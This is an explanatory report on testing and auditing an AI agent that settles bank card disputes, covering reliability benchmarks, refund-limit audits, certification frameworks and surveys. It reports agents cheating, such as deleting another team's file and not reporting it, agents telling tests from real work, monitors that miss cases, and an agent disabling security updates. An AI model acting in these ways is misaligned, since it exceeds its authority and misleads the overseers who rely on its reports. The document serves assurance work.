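An agent that resolves a customer's dispute correctly on one attempt may get it wrong on the next, so recent benchmarks repeat each task and count how often an agent succeeds on every attempt. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. The agent had to follow a written policy, and software checked whether it had changed the right records and no others.

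| Model | Average success on one try | Tasks completed on all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of completing each task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. So it must be highly reliable on nearly half the tasks and much less reliable on the rest. A bank can therefore let the agent handle the kinds of dispute it always gets right and send the others to case handlers.

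Models with similar scores can fail in different ways, and some failures are harder to correct than others. Money sent to the wrong person, for example, is usually harder to put right than a dispute left unfinished. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of runs, almost as often as Claude Opus 5. But a wrong change to the records was the main fault in 8.3% of GPT-5.4's failures (about 2.9% of all its runs), compared with 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures (about 0.7% of all its runs). Most of the other failures began with a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover.

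Bank customer service has been especially hard for agents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about 700 linked documents on a fictional bank's products and rules. In March 2026, the best agents completed only about 25.5% of tasks on one try. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that the best models reached only about 40% even when the necessary documents were already in the prompt. Stronger models have come out since, so the bank should test its own model on its own rules before relying on either figure.

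*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that newer ones were considerably more accurate but only slightly more reliable. One of its reliability measures was whether a model gave the same result when it repeated a task. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds in all ten runs or fails in all ten scores 1, and one that succeeds in five scores 0. The study reports harm separately from its overall reliability score, because good average behaviour could otherwise hide a rare catastrophe.

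### How often agents cheat

An agent can also appear to complete a task by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

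| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in this table mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

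An agent can score well on ordinary tasks and still cheat. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5, but it cheated more than four times as often in Gray Swan's tests. The bank could use Gray Swan's results to choose a model, but not to predict how often that model would cheat on card disputes. For example, if the bank's prompt stresses closing cases quickly, the agent might refuse claims without opening the evidence, which a trace check can catch.

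Published rates may be too low because detection is imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated monitor that reads an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In a similar study, NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found, which removes false alarms but does not find the cases the tool missed.

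### When the agent recognises a test

Test results can mislead if the agent behaves differently in tests than in real work. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. The dispute agent might recognise a test from customers called Jane Doe, merchants that do not exist or a payment history with only three entries. It might then follow the rules more carefully than it would with a real customer, or less carefully because nobody would lose money. In either case, the bound from 300 clean cases would apply only to its behaviour in tests, and adding more cases of the same kind would not change that.

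The bank can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by replaying real disputes through the live software, with payments and letters blocked at the last step. It can also compare the results with expert review. If the agent makes no errors in 300 tests but six in 400 live cases, chance could explain the difference. But an agent with a 1.5% failure rate would pass all 300 tests only about 1% of the time, so the bank should look for something that differs between the tests and real work.

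### Assurance cases and their critics

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. British regulators have required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, under the name of safety case. The dispute agent's case could start from the claim that it wrongly decides at most 3% of disputes over £100 or less:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
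|---|---|---|
| The agent decides known cases correctly | No errors in 300 settled disputes | Test cases that omit older payments |
| It follows the required steps | Trace checks on every refund | Required checks that did not run |
| It performs as well on live cases | Six errors in 400 reviewed disputes | Reviewers who saw the agent's decision first |
| The live system is the one the bank tested | Versions in the action records | A change the vendor did not announce |

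The last column addresses the main criticism, that people arguing a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes this objection and recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had recently been completed, but an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paper exercise.

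*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar document for finance, meant to avoid this. Each profile is a claim that one particular agent works reliably within stated limits on its autonomy, setting, actions and controls. Every part of the claim has a test that it can fail. If the claim includes people approving each important action, but the logs show them accepting everything without thought, that part is false. Failing a minimum safety requirement blocks the profile, however good the agent's average performance is.

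A profile has three possible levels of evidence, which are the institution's own documents, its own tests, and tests by an independent assessor. The whole profile takes the level of its weakest part, so independent testing of the agent's permissions cannot make up for an untested claim about human approval. Only the independent level answers Leveson's objection even partly, because at the other two the institution judges its own agent. The proposal is a draft. The profile covers whether an agent operates reliably within its limits, not whether its decisions are fair or lawful.

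### When a change requires new tests

Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a profile, changes that require some retesting, and changes that do not affect the claim. For the dispute agent, the bank could apply the distinction like this:

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor releases a new version | Everything, followed by extra expert review |
| Prompt | New guidance on when to refuse a claim | Everything, because a prompt can affect any decision |
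| Tool | The transaction search starts to include pending payments | Cases that use the tool, and a sample of the rest |
| Policy | The limit without sign-off rises from £100 to £150 | The new limit, and new cases between £100 and £150 |
| Disputes | A new kind of fraud appears | New cases of that kind |
| Appearance | The bank changes the logo on its letters | Nothing |

An agent that collects notes on its customers can start to behave differently from the version the bank tested, even if no engineer changes it. When Huyut gave agents a long but harmless history of their customer, violations rose from 9.6% to 11.1%.

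The bank should record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy with every test result, and change one of them at a time where it can. If it replaces the model and rewrites the prompt in the same week, and errors then rise, it will not know which change to reverse.

A vendor may also update a model without notice. The bank can ask for a fixed version and run the same 50 test cases every night to detect changes. If an update raised the failure rate to 5%, the chance of at least one failure in the 50 cases would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance on any one night would be about 39%, and repeating the same cases on later nights might not improve it much. The nightly run can reveal a serious fault quickly, but the bank still needs to run the full tests after every known update.

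## How auditors test the controls

The bank chose its own test cases and reviewers, and it has a lot to gain from a good result. An auditor from outside the team that runs the agent checks the agent's controls. The auditor may work for the bank or for another firm.

### From a duty to a finding

Legal duties are usually too general to test. For example, the FCA expects a firm to control the risks its agent creates, but an auditor needs a claim that could be proved false. The auditor derives this claim in stages, starting with a control objective, which is the specific result a control should achieve.

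| Stage | For the bank's refunds |
|---|---|
| Duty | Control the risks the agent creates |
| Control objective | Nobody receives more than £100 on one dispute unless a case handler approves it first |
| Control | The enforcement point adds up the refunds on each dispute and sends any that would take the total past £100 to a case handler |
| Test | Compare every refund with the limit, and try to get past it |
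| Finding | What went wrong, why, and what it could lead to |

A control is designed effectively if it would meet its objective when working as intended. It operates effectively if it worked that way throughout the period. A limit that checked each refund separately would be poorly designed, because two £60 refunds would both pass. If an engineer switched off a well-designed limit for a week, it would not have operated effectively.

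*AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, requires them to test both the design and the operation of a company's controls over financial reporting. Its method also suits other controls. It ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and reperformance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Asking staff does not provide enough evidence by itself to conclude that a control is effective.

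The standard also forbids auditors from concluding that a control works because they found no errors. If no customer disputed more than £100 all year, no refund would exceed £100 whether or not the bank had a limit.

### Testing the £100 limit

Suppose an internal auditor tests the claim "the agent cannot refund above £100 without sign-off" for April to September 2026. She needs the population, which is every refund the limit should have covered. She takes it from the payments system because the agent's log might be missing the refunds she is looking for. She watches an engineer run the query, which returns 18,240 refunds.

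She then has to prove that this list is complete. Its total agrees with the bank's accounts, and its payment numbers have no unexplained gaps. She also searches for refunds under other labels, such as goodwill payments, which the query would have missed. When she matches the list against the enforcement point's log, one £140 refund has no matching decision. *SOX radar*, published by the audit software vendor AuditBoard, reports that auditors increasingly have to prove completeness, and that lists of software changes are among the hardest to prove complete.

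Such a list matters when auditors next inspect the policy and its change history. The limit was £100 on the last day of September. But on Saturday 13 June an engineer had raised it to £1,000 to clear a backlog, and put it back nine hours later. The same engineer wrote and approved both changes. An auditor who looked only at the current policy would have seen nothing wrong.

Next, the auditor attempts forbidden calls on a test copy of the live system, where no money moves. She sends them herself, bypassing the language model, because the model might decline a chat request to refund £150, and she would not learn whether the refund limit works.

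| Attempt | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £100.00 on a new dispute | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refund £100.01 on a new dispute | A case handler decides | A case handler decides |
| Refund £60 twice on one dispute | A case handler decides the second | A case handler decides the second |
| Send two £60 refunds on one dispute at the same instant | A case handler decides one of them | A case handler decides one of them |
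| Send £150 straight to the payments system with the agent's credential | Refused | Paid |

Auditors have often accepted a screenshot of one blocked attempt as proof that a control works. AuditBoard warns that this may no longer be enough. In this case, a screenshot of the second attempt would not have shown that the control failed on the last one.

She then reperforms 30 of the decisions, including some refusals by the enforcement point, by running the policy version in force at the time on the recorded call and the state of the dispute. All 30 give the recorded result. Software can easily add up refunds, so she checks the totals for every dispute instead of a sample. In 612 disputes the customer received more than £100, and 607 of these have an approval dated before the payment. She picks 40 of the 607 and checks that the case handler had the authority to approve and saw the right amount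 and account.

That leaves five exceptions to follow up:

| Exceptions | Explanation | Did the limit fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Three disputes on 13 June | The limit was £1,000 at the time | Yes |
| The £140 refund missing from the log | An engineer repairing a fault paid it directly with the agent's credential | Yes |
| One dispute on 1 April | A case handler on the night shift approved it at 00:20. The system stored this as 23:20 on 31 March in universal time, so the auditor's extract missed it | No |

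The PCAOB judges how serious a weakness is by what could happen, even if no harm has resulted yet. It accepts that a control can be effective despite occasional deviations, and four failures in 612 is a low rate, but for nine hours the agent could have paid £1,000 on any dispute, and its credential still works without the enforcement point. Both are faults of design, because the bank doesn't require a second person to approve policy changes and the payments system doesn't check where the agent's requests come from. The auditor should therefore report that the claim is false, although the agent itself broke the limit on only three disputes.

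The bank might reply that the head of card disputes receives a daily report of large refunds. Auditors call this a compensating control, because it could catch what the first control missed. The report helps only if it is precise enough to show a £140 refund without an approval and she reads it. If the bank instead repairs both faults, the new controls have to run for some time before the auditor can conclude that they operate effectively.

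### Fixed rules, people and language models

The auditor could rely on a handful of forbidden calls because code treats every refund the same way until somebody changes it. Most of the work is therefore testing who can change the code and the policy. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones if these wider IT controls are effective. In later years, an auditor who can show that an automated control has not changed may also rely on an earlier test of it, a practice known as benchmarking.

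People may approve requests more carefully on some days than others, so auditors sample human decisions from across the whole audit period. For a control that people perform many times a day, auditors commonly check 25 to 60 cases. Even if 25 cases show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%.

The argument for testing software only a few times does not apply to a language model. If the bank let a model approve refunds above £100, one correct refusal would show little about the next case, which might differ by a single sentence in a merchant's reply. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, says that agents may act differently even when their prompts appear identical, which makes results harder to reproduce and assurance harder to give.

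| Control | Who or what decides | How to test it | When an old test stops counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 limit | Fixed code | Each rule and its boundaries, plus control over changes | The code or policy changes |
| Sign-off above £100 | A case handler | A sample from the whole period | Staff or workload change |
| Whether to refund or refuse | A language model | A larger sample covering each kind of dispute, with repeated runs | The model, prompt, tools or disputes change |

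When auditors test operating effectiveness, they also check whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. They can look at a case handler's training and past decisions, but the closest equivalent for a model is test results for the exact version in use.

Models are easier to test than people in that an auditor can run the same dispute 20 times, whereas a case handler would remember it. But a model's errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of dispute, so the auditor should test some cases of each kind instead of relying on a random sample.

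### The evidence file

The law firm Ropes & Gray advises British financial firms to prepare a "supervisory evidence pack" for the FCA. It would include an inventory of the firm's AI, the senior managers responsible, board minutes, risk assessments, model tests, plans for incidents and a log of repairs. Most of these documents describe how the firm governs AI as a whole. To examine one agent, an auditor also needs its permissions and records:

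| What the bank hands over | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Inventory entry, naming the owner and the senior manager | Who answers for the agent |
| Risk and data protection assessments | Which risks the bank accepted, and why |
| Grant template, with the results of replayed disputes | Whether the agent needs each permission |
| Every version of the policy, with approvals for each change | What the agent could do on a given day |
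| Action records, including refused calls, and an outside copy of the latest hash | What the agent did, and whether anyone altered the records |
| Payments ledger, data access logs and sent letters | Whether the action records are complete and true |
| Approvals, and the catch rate for planted requests | Whether sign-off works |
| Test results, trace checks and expert reviews, with software versions | Whether the agent's decisions were correct |
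| Vendor contracts and assurance reports | What the bank relies on other companies to do |
| Incidents, complaints and repairs | Whether the bank finds and fixes faults |

Each extract should show who produced it, when, and with which query, so the auditor can rerun the query. Records that systems created at the time are better evidence than summaries staff wrote for the audit. References to letters and payment histories are enough until the auditor selects a case.

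Before an audit, the bank could pick a refund from six months ago and see how long it takes to assemble this evidence. Missing records are much easier to deal with before a regulator asks for them.

### What certificates and frameworks cover

A company that buys an agent usually cannot audit the vendor itself, so it relies on reports from outside assessors. The most common is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory.

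A Type 1 report assesses whether controls were suitably designed as of one date. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, covers the controls on its platform for running AI evaluations as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026), a sample from a compliance company, notes that this doesn't guarantee the controls will remain effective after the period ends.

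The choice of criteria determines what an audit can show about an agent. Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers security, availability and confidentiality from September 2025 to January 2026. It is a public report on a platform that includes the company's Agentforce agents. It does not list processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. If a bank ran its dispute agent on the platform, the report would give it evidence that the platform protected customers' data, but not that the agent paid the right refunds.

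Five other frameworks are relevant to the bank:

- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Independent bodies issue certificates, normally for three years with yearly checks.
- NIST SP 800-53 is a US government catalogue of security controls, including least privilege, separation of duties and audit logs. In August 2025 NIST proposed adding overlays for AI, which would select and adapt controls for particular kinds of system. Two of them would cover single agents and groups of agents.
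- PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, and it applies to organisations that handle card data. It requires least privilege for accounts that software uses as well as for people. Organisations must keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for analysis.
- AIUC-1 is a standard written specifically for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for them. Certificates last a year, and the agent has to go through technical tests at least every quarter.
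- Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and inform users.

| Framework | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accountant found that the described controls met the chosen criteria on a date or over a period | Criteria and systems outside the report, and later periods |
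| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a working system for managing AI | Whether a particular agent is safe or accurate |
| NIST SP 800-53 | An assessor found that selected controls were in place; NIST issues no certificate | Whether the selection suits an agent, until the overlays are ready |
| PCI DSS | An assessment found the required protection for card data | Refund limits and the merits of decisions |
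| AIUC-1 | An agent met the standard's requirements and passed its tests | The permissions and policy that each customer sets up |
| Singapore's framework | Nothing formal; there is no certificate | Whether the organisation follows the advice |

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing how an agent behaves. Its issuer gains when more companies buy certificates, but an insurer also has reason to be strict, because careless certification would lead to claims. An agent with access to every customer's account would have too much access even if it were certified.

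The bank can use the same evidence for more than one framework. Its test of the £100 limit could support a SOC 2 report that covers processing integrity, and the same change history would help with a PCI DSS assessment if the agent's systems handle card data.

### Whether certificates reward paperwork

Critics say that companies can get a certificate by producing the right documents while their systems stay insecure. Some of the sharpest criticism of SOC 2 comes from accountants who do the examinations. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, dozens of software vendors now promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, and some refer their customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. One experienced examiner says some firms' reports are identical except for the client's logo. A rushed examiner may also rely too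 much on what staff say, which is the weakest kind of evidence.

The arrangement can also threaten an auditor's independence. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers* warns against contracts that limit an accountant's ability to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. If a vendor sends an accounting firm most of its clients, the firm has an incentive to report few problems with those clients.

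The vendors reply that their tools make audits cheaper and easier to obtain. The accountants partly agree, since software that collects records directly from a client's systems is more useful than dozens of screenshots. They blame examiners who break the profession's standards, and argue that careful clients value findings because they show what to repair. The AICPA planned closer attention to firms that perform SOC 2 work from 1 June 2026, including early contact with their peer reviewers (the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*).

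Stricter reviews could reduce careless auditing, but they would not change what a report covers. Even an excellent SOC 2 examination can leave out the agent if the company's description of its system does not include it. Anyone relying on a report should check which systems, criteria and dates it covers, and whether the examiner reperformed controls or mostly asked about them. A report with a few well-explained exceptions may be better evidence than one with none, because the exceptions show that the examiner looked for problems.

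### The Five Eyes guidance

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five partner agencies on 1 May. The guidance is not binding and leads to no certificate, but an auditor could reasonably ask why an organisation had departed from it. It divides the risks of agents into five categories:

| Risk | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, and an attacker who takes over one of its tools can approve payments |
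| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on an old permission check, and an attacker gets from there to the agents that handle refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | One agent invents a fact, and the agents that receive its output accept it as true |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment together, and nobody can tell which one caused an error |

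The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and listing it in a registry, which the organisation regularly compares with the agents running. An agent missing from the registry gets no access. The organisation should check authority at every request instead of once at start-up, and use short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. Agents should not change their own privileges, and they may delegate authority only with an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants.

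Organisations should state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. They should log agents' use of tools in a form people can read, keep a unified log of exchanges between agents, and compare agents' reports with independent monitoring. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

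Most of this supports the controls the bank already has. The recommendation that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes is more doubtful, because their agreement may add little if they all rely on the same case file.

It is harder to judge whether the bank should use the agent at all. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A £40 refund may be low-risk, but a customer's transactions are sensitive. To depart from this advice, the bank would have to show that the narrow grant, the limit and the delay on payments reduce the risk enough. The guidance does allow organisations to give agents more access and autonomy gradually, but only as results justify it. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS gives similar advice after interviewing 154 executives, and compares an agent's first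 months to a new employee's probation.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated part of the guidance, telling organisations to monitor agents throughout a task and to have a way to stop them.

### Surveys of current practice

Many organisations would struggle to produce the bank's evidence file. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in October 2026, 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took (Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The 70% figure covers only recently dropped approvals, so these organisations may still require sign-off for other actions.

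Illumio, which sponsored the survey of respondents in ten markets, sells software for limiting what systems can reach, so it benefits from alarming results about access (Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). But that interest alone does not easily explain some of the findings. 84% of respondents said they had visibility into AI's access to data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action. 69% thought that limiting access mattered more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. An Illumio executive suggests that companies postpone the list until they understand the agent better, and then rarely return to it.

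In a smaller survey with more exact questions, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates polled 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which also sells security products. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. About 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents. Only 34% checked an agent's authority at the moment it acted, and the others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. Many had also ended agent trials without withdrawing the agents' credentials.

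Other sponsored surveys point the same way:

- In a Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, 82% of enterprises had found agents they did not know about, according to TechInformed.
- Trellix, another security vendor, surveyed 600 heads of security and found that detecting and responding to incidents took 15 hours on average (Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*).
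- In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% saw a gap in how their organisations approve and control AI (Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

All these figures are self-reported, and nobody inspected the respondents' systems. Such answers can be unreliable. In the Cequence survey, about 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but only 32.7% said they set agents up with least privilege.
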